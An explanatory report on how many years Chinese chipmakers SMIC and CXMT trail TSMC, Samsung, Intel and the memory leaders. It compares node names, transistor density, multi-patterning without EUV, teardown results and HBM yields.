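# How far China trails the leading chipmakers in process technology

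## What a process node is and what "years behind" can mean

Published estimates of how far Chinese chipmakers trail the world's leaders in manufacturing technology range from one year to fifteen. The leaders are TSMC of Taiwan (which makes chips that other companies design), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. In China, SMIC makes logic chips (processors), CXMT makes DRAM (the working memory of computers and phones) and YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. Some of the spread in estimates reflects uncertainty about what these companies can do, but much of it arises because people use "years behind" for several different quantities and compare manufacturing processes by names that no longer correspond to any physical measurement.

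A chip is a piece of silicon that can carry many billions of transistors, or electrical switches, under layers of metal wiring. Manufacturers build many chips at once on a round silicon wafer. A process is the whole recipe for making them, including the dimensions, materials and design rules, and a process node is a generation of such processes.

### Node names

Nodes have names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm", where a nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, writes that the number once referred to two dimensions on the chip that were about equal for a long time: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

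In the mid-1990s (1997, according to Intel), chipmakers began shrinking gates faster than other features, so the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Intel's "22 nm" node of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a wire half-pitch of 40 nm and transistor fins 8 nm wide. The numbers in node names kept getting smaller even though they no longer matched these measurements. Samsung (2022) reported that its first "3 nm" process reduced chip area by only 16% compared with its "5 nm" process, whereas the old rule would have halved it.

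Labels are also unreliable for comparing one company with another. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a laboratory study of a Chinese phone processor, estimates that a process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre would match both TSMC's N5, which belongs to the 5 nm generation, and Samsung's SF4, which Samsung places in its 4 nm generation. Intel's "10 nm" process competed with TSMC's "7 nm", according to VentureBeat's *Intel aims to regain chip manufacturing leadership by 2025* (2021). In July 2021 Intel renamed the latest version of its process "Intel 7", which made it look a generation closer to TSMC by label without any change in manufacturing.

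### Transistor density

Engineers who want a physical measure of a process use transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area is an unreliable way to measure it, because the result depends heavily on what the designers put on the chip, especially how much memory. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr revived an older formula based on two standard circuits found in almost every design. One is the two-input NAND gate, a simple logic circuit of four transistors. The other is the scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit and lets test equipment read it out.

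Density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights reflect the usual mix of very small and very large circuits. In an invented example, a NAND gate with 4 transistors in 0.04 square micrometres has a density of 100 MTr/mm², and a flip-flop with 30 transistors in 0.25 square micrometres has a density of 120 MTr/mm². The weighted density of the process is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 120 = 108 MTr/mm². By comparison, Moore puts the real 7 nm node at about 100 MTr/mm².

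Bohr worked for Intel, which stood to gain from a measure that ignored its rivals' node names. The formula is well suited to Chinese chips because outsiders can apply it without the maker's help. A teardown laboratory slices the chip, photographs it under an electron microscope, and measures the height of the standard circuits and the spacing of the gates to calculate the circuits' areas.

The figure leaves out on-chip memory, which packs so much more tightly than logic that Bohr wanted its density reported separately. Moore cites a memory array on TSMC's 5 nm process with the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm², about twice that process's logic density. The figure also doesn't show that a single process can have several logic densities. TSMC's N6, a refinement of its 7 nm process, comes with a set of dense standard circuits and a set of larger, faster ones, and designers mix the two on one chip.

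Density also doesn't measure a chip's speed, its power use, the share of chips that work, or the cost of making them. STEEL Team and colleagues regard the density formula as the best metric for comparing processes themselves, yet they found that SMIC's newest process, which is about as dense as N6, is less mature and more expensive. Comparing a single dimension is even more misleading, since the finest wires in that SMIC process are closer together than those in Intel's far more advanced 18A chips.

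### DUV, EUV and multi-patterning

Transistor density depends heavily on lithography, the printing of patterns with light. The manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it from a mask, a plate carrying the design of one layer. It then washes away part of the film and etches the material this uncovers. It repeats these steps for each layer.

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. Chinese companies can still buy most DUV equipment but no EUV machines. One DUV exposure can print lines at a pitch of roughly 80 nm, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. The finest wires of a 7 nm-class chip need about half that pitch, which DUV machines can reach through multi-patterning, where a single layer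 is made in several patterning steps.

The most direct method is to divide the pattern between two masks, print every other line with the first, and fill in the rest with the second. The second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first, and any misplacement (overlay error) makes one gap too narrow and its neighbour too wide. Self-aligned double patterning avoids this particular error, because only one exposure sets the position of the lines:

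1. The manufacturer prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It lays a thin film over everything and etches straight down, so that the film survives only on the two side walls of each line.
3. It dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line stood, at a pitch of 40 nm.
4. It etches the layer underneath, using the walls as a stencil.
5. With at least one further mask, it cuts the long parallel lines into the pieces that the circuit needs.

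For quadruple patterning, the manufacturer uses the walls from step 3 as new temporary lines and repeats steps 2 and 3. Each printed line then yields four lines at a quarter of the original pitch.

Each round of this process occupies deposition and etching machines, keeps the wafer in the factory longer and often needs another mask. The lines also become less evenly spaced. Some gaps lie where a temporary line stood and others lie between two temporary lines, so a slight error in line width or film thickness makes wide and narrow gaps alternate. A second round compounds the error. Samsung (2018) estimated that EUV could print with one mask a layer for which DUV needed up to four, and that its 7 nm process therefore used about 20% fewer masks overall. Samsung was advertising its own EUV process, but TSMC's decisions also suggest that EUV has advantages. TSMC first made 7 nm chips in large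 numbers with DUV alone, then replaced some DUV layers with EUV in N6 "for better yield and shorter cycle time", according to its annual report for 2020. A company without EUV can therefore make 7 nm chips commercially, but going further costs it more.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work, and extra steps lower it. If each step independently ruins one chip in a thousand, 61% of the chips still work after 500 steps and 55% after 600. The extra steps also make each wafer more expensive, and that higher cost is spread over fewer working chips.

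### When the leaders began production

The dates below are the companies' own where they have published one. The rows follow the companies' labels, with all the looseness that implies.

| Class | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | April 2018 | October 2018 (start of wafer production) | by July 2021 (Intel 7) |
| 5 nm | second quarter of 2020 | third quarter of 2020 (first shipments) | September 2023 (Intel 4, in Ireland) |
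| 3 nm | December 2022 | June 2022 ("initial production") | 2024 (Intel 3) |
| 2 nm | fourth quarter of 2025 | fourth quarter of 2025 | fourth quarter of 2025 (Intel 18A) |

These entries do not all mark the same event. A new process usually goes through trial runs, then a first shipment to a customer, then volume production, when the factory makes chips in commercial quantities. The industry has no agreed number of wafers that counts as volume production. Samsung's 3 nm date is six months before TSMC's, but Samsung announced initial production, while TSMC (2022) held a ceremony on 29 December for volume production. For 5 nm, Samsung (2020) reported only that shipments had begun; Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* dates TSMC's volume production to the quarter before.

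Intel's dates are even less precise. TechPowerUp (2021) described Intel 7 as already in volume production when it received that name, so the process is older than its entry. Intel (2023) announced high-volume production of Intel 4 in Ireland, but said a factory in Oregon had done the early volume work. Intel 3 was ready for manufacturing at the end of 2023 and reached high volume in Oregon in 2024. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* dates high-volume production of Intel 3 in Ireland to 2024, but the company's annual report dates it to 2025, according to *Intel brings 3nm production to Europe in 2025* (Flaherty, 2025). Depending on the milestone, Intel 3 dates from 2023, 2024 or 2025.

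If an analyst calculates the lag by subtracting the date the leader started volume production from the date the follower shipped its first chip, the result will be too short. Volume production also does not guarantee good yields. Intel reported that 18A had reached high-volume manufacturing by the end of 2025, but its yields remained below the company's internal targets, according to Analytics India Magazine.

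In late 2026 the frontier is the 2 nm class, which all three leading chipmakers have in production. TSMC says it began production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Samsung (2026) reports the same quarter. Samsung planned to follow with a second generation of 2 nm in the second half of 2026. TSMC's chief executive, quoted by SemiWiki, said the company planned to follow in the same period with an improved 2 nm process and with A16, which is short for 16 ångströms, or 1.6 nm. TSMC plans to begin production of the next full step, A14, in 2028.

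### Three meanings of "years behind"

The date lag is the time between the leader starting volume production of a process and the follower starting volume production of an equivalent one. Calculating it requires both dates and a judgement, usually based on transistor density, that the two processes are equivalent. It measures only past progress.

The product lag is the age of the leader-made product that the follower's new product matches in performance. It depends on chip design as well as manufacturing. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the phone processor that STEEL Team and colleagues took apart, performs about as well as Android flagship phones three years older, although SMIC made it on a process comparable to one that TSMC had in production in 2020. The lag also varies between parts of the same chip. The Kirin's fastest processor core does about as much work per clock cycle as a core design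 from 2021, and less than Apple's M1 from 2020.

Catch-up time is a forecast of how many years the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. By then, the leader will normally have advanced further.

Two invented companies, North and South, show how the date lag and the catch-up time can differ. North improves its process by one step a year, reaching step 10 in 2010 and step 15 in 2015. South brings step 10 into volume production in 2015, so its date lag is five years. If South also advances one step a year, it reaches step 15 in 2020, and its catch-up time, measured from 2015, is five years too. If South manages only one step every two years, its catch-up time is ten years, and by 2025 North is ten steps ahead instead of five. At two steps a year, South would need only two and a half years. The date lag and the catch-up time agree only when both companies advance at the same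 pace, and a company that loses access to the best machines may well advance more slowly.

The figure also grows each year that South ships nothing new. If South's best process in 2016 is still step 10, which North had in 2010, South is six years behind, although the lag at launch remains five years. Both numbers are correct, but a reader can reconcile them only if each comes with its date.

People also measure the gap in generations, which vary in length. TSMC took about two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm, two and a half from 5 nm to 3 nm, and three from 3 nm to 2 nm. When TSMC started 3 nm production at the end of 2022, a company two generations behind was at 7 nm, which TSMC had first produced in volume less than five years earlier. By the time TSMC started 2 nm production, being two generations behind meant a gap of about five and a half years.

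## How far SMIC trails in logic chips

Most of what outsiders know about SMIC's advanced processes comes from teardown laboratories. These laboratories have found three 7 nm-class processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, each denser than the last.

### N+1 and N+2

N+1 became publicly known in 2022, when TechInsights reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made a bitcoin-mining chip with 7 nm technology. TechInsights, which takes chips apart and sells the analysis, had previously seen nothing finer than 14 nm from SMIC. Its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, describes many similarities between SMIC's and TSMC's 7 nm processes.

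A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats a small calculating circuit many times and needs little memory. TechInsights thought N+1 might lead to "a true 7nm process" with dense memory cells, which implies that SMIC did not have one yet. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, also written for TechInsights, Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited.

A phone processor is much harder to make because it combines processor cores, graphics and large memories on one piece of silicon. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro with such a chip, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights measured the spacing of its gates, transistor fins and lowest wires and found 7 nm dimensions, which are coarser than those of 5 nm chips. According to Hutcheson's *Huawei Strikes Back*, the chip's standard circuits were shorter than those of N+1, so TechInsights called the process N+2. *SMIC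 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced process TechInsights had found at a Chinese chipmaker that could produce a complete processor, including memory, without EUV.

The phone surprised people partly because US sanctions on chipmaking equipment had aimed to hold China at 14 nm. Many journalists and politicians also believed that 7 nm chips required EUV, although TSMC and Intel had both made them without it, as James notes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier in late 2020 and had been selling flagship phones with Qualcomm processors that export controls limited to 4G. Now it had a fast, Chinese-made 5G chip. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes the analysts Dylan Patel and Doug O'Loughlin, who put the Kirin 9000S "probably only 18 months behind" a Qualcomm chip made by Samsung.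 That estimate compares the chips as products, while the process used to make the Kirin was at about the level TSMC had reached in 2018.

### N+3

Huawei stayed on N+2 for its next two flagship processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. The Kirin 9030 followed in the Mate 80 phones of late 2025. Observers had guessed that its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or a reworked N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could confirm any of these. In 2024 ITIF had described N+3 as a coming "5 nm" process with 130 million transistors per mm². TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's process as N+3, a third 7 nm-class process that is denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights' later and more detailed *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reached the same conclusion.

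The actual figure is 113.4, according to a teardown that STEEL Team and colleagues published in June 2026. Their laboratory belongs to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which competes with TechInsights. They sliced the Kirin 9030 Pro in two perpendicular directions and examined the slices with a transmission electron microscope, which can resolve features of a few nanometres. For comparison, they did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6.

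| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 (dense circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of standard circuits | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest wires | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 (calculated below) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Standard circuits sit in rows of equal height, and their width is a multiple of the gate pitch. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3 is 5% denser only because its row height is smaller. SMIC reduced the height partly by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than to the side as in N6. STEEL Team and colleagues found only one set of standard circuits in the Kirin's processor cores, so Huawei's designers may not have had a larger, faster set like the one in N6.

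N+3 compares much less favourably with the current frontier. It is 38% less dense than the densest circuits of Intel's 18A, which implies that Intel's reach about 183 MTr/mm².

Even so, the lowest wires in N+3 are closer together than those in Panther Lake, the processor that Intel ships on 18A, which have a pitch of 36 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* still concludes that N+3 is not competitive with 18A. The lowest wires only connect transistors inside a single standard circuit, whose area depends on its height and the gate pitch. Signals between circuits travel through the layers above. SMIC also has to fit power lines 55 nm wide into the same layer as the lowest wires, whereas Intel moved 18A's power lines to the back of the chip, so the signal wires on the front can sit further apart. 18A allows a pitch as small as 32 nm, but Panther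 Lake relies heavily on larger, faster circuits with looser wiring.

SMIC's tight pitch is also expensive because it appears to need quadruple patterning, while double patterning is enough for the 40 nm wires of N6. This is impressive work with DUV machines, but a company with EUV would have little reason to do it this way.

TechInsights doubts that N+3 can be used for much more than phone chips. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on data-centre chips, which are far larger. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory leaves an average of one random defect in every 200 mm² of silicon. About half of all chips the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) would have no defect, but only 5% of 600 mm² chips would. Designers can reduce these losses by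 adding spare cores and switching off broken ones. TechInsights also based its argument on a teardown of a phone chip, which cannot show how many chips the factory discarded.

### The date lag

Calculating SMIC's date lag requires a TSMC counterpart for each of its processes. For N+3 the obvious choice is N6, which has almost the same density. We can estimate N+2's density from the change in dimensions between N+2 and N+3. The gate pitch shrank from 63 to 57 nm and the circuit height from 252 to 228 nm, so the same circuit takes up 82% of its former area (57/63 × 228/252 ≈ 0.82). Multiplying N+3's density of 113.4 MTr/mm² by 0.82 gives about 93 MTr/mm² for N+2, assuming that the circuits are the same number of gate pitches wide in both processes.

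That puts N+2 close to N7, TSMC's original 7 nm process, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* also rates the two as comparable. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* equates N+2 with N6 instead, which would cut the lag in 2023 to about three years. N7 is the better match, because N+2 is about 14% less dense than N6 on these figures, and STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+2's memory cells were unusually large even for a 7 nm-class process.

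The lags below are calculations from these matches, not published findings.

| Comparison | SMIC | TSMC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 matched to N7 | 2023 | April 2018 | about 5 years |
| N+3 matched to N6 | late 2025 | 2020 | 5 to 6 years |
| N+3 called "5 nm" and matched to N5 | late 2025 | second quarter of 2020 | about 5½ years |
| N+3 called "7 nm" and matched to N7 | late 2025 | April 2018 | about 7½ years |
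| First 7 nm chip from each company | by July 2021 (N+1) | 2018 | about 3 years |

The first two rows give the best estimate, and they suggest that the lag either stayed at a little over five years between 2023 and 2025 or grew by some months. The dates are too rough to tell which, partly because the N6 date is known only to the year. SMIC must also have started making each chip some months before the phone went on sale, which would shorten both lags a little.

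Calling N+3 a 5 nm process rather than a 7 nm one hardly changes how many years SMIC trails TSMC, because TSMC had both N5 and N6, a 7 nm-class process, in production in 2020. It does change the number of generations, since a 5 nm process is two generations behind TSMC's 2 nm and a 7 nm process is three. N+3's density falls between the two classes, and N5 packs about 22% more transistors than N+3 into the same area.

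SMIC looks much closer when measured by first shipments. Stratfor's *China* (2022), relaying a Bloomberg story about the TechInsights findings, dates production of the mining chip to July 2021 at the latest. The first mass-produced 7 nm chip was the A12 in Apple's 2018 iPhones, according to Techzine. That is a gap of about three years, but it compares a small mining chip with a processor made for millions of phones.

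TechInsights sees the gap growing faster. After the SemiAnalysis teardown, TechInsights' *Can't forecast?* objected to the phrase "significant advancement". The paper estimated that SMIC had fallen from four years behind in 2023 to six. The six-year figure fits the table if the gap is measured to mid-2026, when N6 was about six years old, instead of to the Kirin 9030's launch. The four-year figure is harder to reproduce because it would require matching N+2 to a process TSMC began using in 2019, such as N7+, its first with EUV. If N7 is the right match, SMIC was already five years behind in 2023 and most of the apparent deterioration disappears.

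SMIC does not seem to have introduced a denser process since. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in autumn 2026, consists of two chips bonded face to face. Bùi reports that the upper one is made on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

### The product lag

The Kirin 9030 Pro's product lag of about three years is clear in its graphics performance. In the tests that STEEL Team and colleagues collected, its graphics processor is slightly faster than the one in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, from 2022, while those in the newest Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the Kirin's.

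SMIC trails by more years when power use is taken into account. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts. The equivalent core in Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster at integer arithmetic on similar power, which puts Huawei more than five years behind on this measure. One of Apple's low-power cores draws only one watt and does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core, making it over five times as efficient. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's design and part from the process, since Apple's chips are made on newer TSMC processes that need less voltage for the same speed. Moving to N+3 did not make every core more efficient. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized cores do 7% less integer work per unit of energy than those in the Kirin 9020.

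The Kirin 9050 Pro shows how a company can shorten its product lag without a new process. Huawei split each major block of the processor between two stacked chips, so signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim of 55% more density "at the same process node", along with power savings of 41% in the fastest processor cores and 58% in the graphics. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that the chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026).

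Huawei's density figures, 155 MTr/mm² for the old chip and 238 for the new one, do not belong in the table of processes above. The 238 figure divides the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one layer. Even the 155 figure is well above the 113.4 that STEEL Team and colleagues calculated for N+3 from its standard circuits.

### Three years, five years or more than ten

In August 2024 the Japanese teardown company TechanaLye concluded that SMIC was approaching a level three years behind TSMC, as Nikkei Asia reported in *China’s chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows*. TechanaLye's chief executive, Hiroharu Shimizu, compared the Kirin 9010, which SMIC made for a Huawei phone released in April 2024, with the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made at 5 nm for a 2021 Huawei phone. The SMIC chip measured 118.4 mm² and the TSMC chip 107.8 mm², and they performed about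 equally well.

This is a reasonable estimate of the product lag, although TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in late 2020, so the older chip was closer to three and a half years old. It is weak evidence about SMIC's process, because Huawei's designers had several years to improve on the Kirin 9000, and Shimizu credits them with part of the result. The chips also differ in contents despite their similar area. STEEL Team and colleagues note that the Kirin 9000 had three cores for AI calculations and its successors on N+2 had only two, probably to save space. The comparison also leaves out yield, and Nikkei Asia acknowledges that a difference remained there. On process alone, N+2 in 2024 was at the level TSMC had reached six years earlier.

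ITIF's estimate of five years, also from August 2024, is about right for manufacturing, since it agrees with the date lag for N+2. But it adds no independent evidence, because ITIF took the number from an article in *Foreign Affairs* and does not name the two processes or dates behind it. ITIF applies the figure to high-volume manufacturing in one place and to "design and fabrication" in another, although the lags in design and manufacturing can be quite different. In the same report, ITIF puts the design of the Mate 60 Pro within 18 to 24 months of its competitors.

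Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads Taiwan's National Science Council, gave the highest of the three estimates in reply to the TechanaLye story. He told legislators in 2024 that the gap might exceed ten years, arguing that TSMC was advancing to 2 nm while its Chinese rival could barely produce 7 nm chips. The word "barely" was already doubtful, since analysts cited by ITIF expected Huawei to ship perhaps 40 million Mate 60 Pro phones that year.

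The larger problem is that the node comparison cannot yield a ten-year lag if the lag means the time since TSMC reached SMIC's current level. TSMC took about seven and a half years to go from volume production at 7 nm to volume production at 2 nm, which it had not yet started when Wu spoke. A figure above ten makes sense only as a catch-up time, with SMIC not reaching TSMC's 2024 level until after 2034. That may well prove true for a company without EUV, but Wu's comparison of current processes doesn't show how fast SMIC will advance.

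## How far CXMT and YMTC trail in memory chips

Engineers measure the density of memory chips in bits per square millimetre. The density formula for logic chips does not work for memory, because most of a memory chip is one cell repeated billions of times.

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the wiring when the chip reads or writes. Manufacturers fit in more bits by shrinking the cell, and they label the successive shrinks 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron, an American company, writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. Flash makers mostly add bits by stacking more layers of cells, so they identify each generation by its number of layers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside an AI processor. Its generations run from HBM2 through HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4, each faster than the last, and a stack may be 8, 12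 or more chips high. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix lead in both DRAM and HBM, along with Micron.

### CXMT's main DRAM process

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on its fourth-generation process, G4. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) rate G4 as equivalent to 1z in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. For physical evidence, STEEL Team and colleagues examined Huawei's Mate 80 phones and found memory from both Samsung and CXMT in the 16 GB Pro Max version. The CXMT package dates from November 2025 and holds eight chips. Their approximate dimensions, taken from X-ray scans, imply an area of roughly 53 mm² for each 16-gigabit chip, which fits G4's known density of about 0.3 gigabits per mm². Chip size is weaker evidence than the microscope images of the Kirin processor, but it agrees with the 1z rating. The Samsung memory in the 12 GB phone was one generation newer, made on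 a 1a process that Samsung has used in volume since 2022.

According to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), the leaders were shipping 1c by late 2025, which put G4 three generations behind. We can measure the lag in years by comparing when each side began making 1z-class memory. Micron announced volume production of 1z in August 2019. CXMT started making DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, on its 16 nm technology in late 2024, according to Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost*. The lag was therefore a little over five years, about the same as SMIC's in logic.

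TechInsights, as quoted by SemiWiki, put CXMT's lag at three years, counting from 2021, when the leaders began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 chips. That is closer to a product lag than a process lag, because DDR5 specifies how a memory chip communicates and how fast, and a company can meet the standard with larger cells. By the time CXMT had a DDR5 chip, its rivals were making theirs on the 1a and 1b process generations.

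CXMT's product lag in phone memory has almost vanished. It announced mass production of LPDDR6, the newest standard, on 29 August 2026, and the Xiaomi 18 Fold became the world's first flagship phone to use it, according to *长鑫双喜临门* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. But CXMT's older process still makes its chips more expensive to produce. Wang and colleagues estimate that it spends over 30% more per bit of DDR5 than the three leaders. Rolf Bulk, an analyst quoted in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (2026), puts the difference at 20% to 30% and says CXMT is two to three generations behind. Memory was so scarce in 2026 that CXMT could easily absorb the extra cost, and its operating margin in the first quarter was about 70%.

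### The dispute over G5

On 20 September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its next process, G5. Its vice-president Luo Xiaodong called the company's technology "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes", according to China Daily's *CXMT mass-producing G5 DRAM as new 24Gb chips reach flagship phones* (2026). CXMT's main evidence is a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in the active areas, the strips of silicon that contain the cells' transistors. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026), compares this with the 11 to 12 nm of SK Hynix's 1c and places G5 at about that level, but warns that the leaders' node names do not measure the same structure. Three months before the launch, Wang and colleagues had called G5 equivalent to 1a.

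CXMT's other figures fit 1a better. The company says a G5 wafer holds at least 50% more chips than a G4 wafer, counting faulty ones. Micron advertised a 40% gain in density from 1z to 1α and a further 35% from 1α to 1β, or 89% in total (1.40 × 1.35 = 1.89). If G4 matches 1z, a 50% gain puts G5 just past 1a and well short of 1b.

The capacitors support the same conclusion. CXMT reports that they are 45 times as deep as they are wide. Zakaria gives a ratio of 40 for the 1x era and estimates closer to 60 for the most advanced processes. G5 also has high-κ metal gates, which reduce leakage in the transistors around the memory array and which other manufacturers adopted at around 1z. Not all companies calculate such figures the same way, so a teardown of a G5 chip could still show this conclusion to be wrong.

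CXMT's "mass production" also needs qualifying. Luo said the new chips had "fully entered" mainstream Chinese flagship phones, but CXMT acknowledged in a company notice that G5 yields would take time to improve and that it was not yet selling G5 products on a large scale, 快科技 reports. CXMT is still ahead of the schedule TechInsights gave in early 2025, when it expected sample production in the second half of 2026, according to DIGITIMES.

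The choice of counterpart changes the lag far more for G5 than for any of SMIC's processes. These lags are also calculated from the dates.

| Comparison | CXMT | Leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 matched to 1z | late 2024 | August 2019 (Micron) | a little over 5 years |
| G5 matched to 1a | September 2026 | January 2021 (Micron), 2022 (Samsung) | 4 to 5½ years |
| G5 matched to 1c | September 2026 | 2025 | 1 to 2 years |
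| First DDR5 chips | late 2024 | 2021 | about 3 years |

On the better-supported match with 1a, CXMT has roughly kept pace since 2024 without clearly closing the gap.

### How far DRAM can go without EUV

CXMT can produce the 11.95 nm half-pitch (a 23.9 nm pitch) with DUV machines because it uses self-aligned quadruple patterning. The temporary lines it prints can be about 96 nm apart, four times the final pitch, which a single DUV exposure can achieve. Memory makers have also used this technique for longer than logic makers.

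The contacts are harder to make. Each cell needs tiny vertical connections from its transistor to the capacitor and to the line that carries data out, and these must not touch the control line buried alongside. The room for error shrinks as the cells do. Micron nevertheless reached 1β with DUV alone, and it uses EUV for just one layer in 1γ. Zakaria infers that CXMT can also reach 1β, but that without EUV the next generation will either be impossible or have ruinously low yields. He cites an estimate that EUV adds three to five percentage points of yield at advanced nodes and removes 20% to 30% of the process steps.

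Micron's history supports the first half of that forecast better than the second. Micron was free to buy EUV machines, so its switch at 1γ marks the point where they became worth the money. DUV may have remained possible at a higher cost. CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, and its owners kept funding it through nearly a decade of losses. Even after its first annual profit, in 2025, it had an accumulated deficit of about 37 billion yuan (some $5 billion). CXMT might therefore use a 1c-class process that Micron would have rejected as uneconomic, though probably in small volumes or at low yields.

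### HBM

Estimates of the HBM lag differ mainly because they refer to different milestones. Zafar's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years* relays the Seoul Economic Daily's figure of three years, which is based on CXMT being technically able to make HBM3, with yield still a constraint. The range of three to four years in DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* refers to an October 2025 schedule, under which CXMT had already given Huawei HBM3 samples and would mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in June 2022, a little over three years before CXMT's samples and about four years before its planned mass production. Only the four-year gap compares mass production at both companies.

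The gap in HBM3E could be put at about two and a half years. SK Hynix started volume production in March 2024, and CXMT was making small quantities by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. But this compares SK Hynix's volume production with what Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls risk production, meaning manufacture before a process has proved itself. Tom's Hardware expected mass production in 2027 at the earliest. In late October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans said several Chinese chip designers had samples, and one of them expected limited production within two months, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). One also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which would put the product lag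 at more than four years.

No published account shows CXMT making HBM3E in volume by early December 2026. Its HBM3 output has been small. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM of any kind. In June 2026 they thought it was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E.

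The leaders have moved to HBM4, which Samsung was selling in growing quantities by July 2026. SMIC's lag in logic processes makes this generation harder for CXMT too. An HBM stack sits on a base die, which routes data between the stack and the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung make the HBM4 base die on a logic process. Micron stayed with a DRAM process and reached about 9 gigabits per second per connection, while its rivals exceeded 10. Zakaria expects that CXMT will have to accept a similar compromise or use an older 12 nm logic process.

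### HBM yields

Wang and colleagues model the yield of CXMT's 8-high HBM3 in two stages. About 35% of the DRAM chips on a wafer are good enough to stack. HBM chips are larger than ordinary DRAM chips and must meet stricter requirements, so more of them fail. About 70% of the finished stacks then work, since heat, warping, cracks and bad bonds spoil the rest. The overall yield is therefore about 24.5% (0.35 × 0.70).

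From 800 DRAM chips, CXMT would get 280 good ones, enough for 35 eight-high stacks. About 24 of those would work, compared with 100 if there were no losses. Taller stacks are riskier because one bad chip or bond can ruin all the chips in a stack. If the 30% stacking loss comes from eight equally risky bonding steps, each step succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

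These are a research firm's model inputs, not measurements from CXMT's factory. Reuters' sources independently put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Their figure is for a newer product and does not separate the two stages, so it agrees only roughly with the model inputs.

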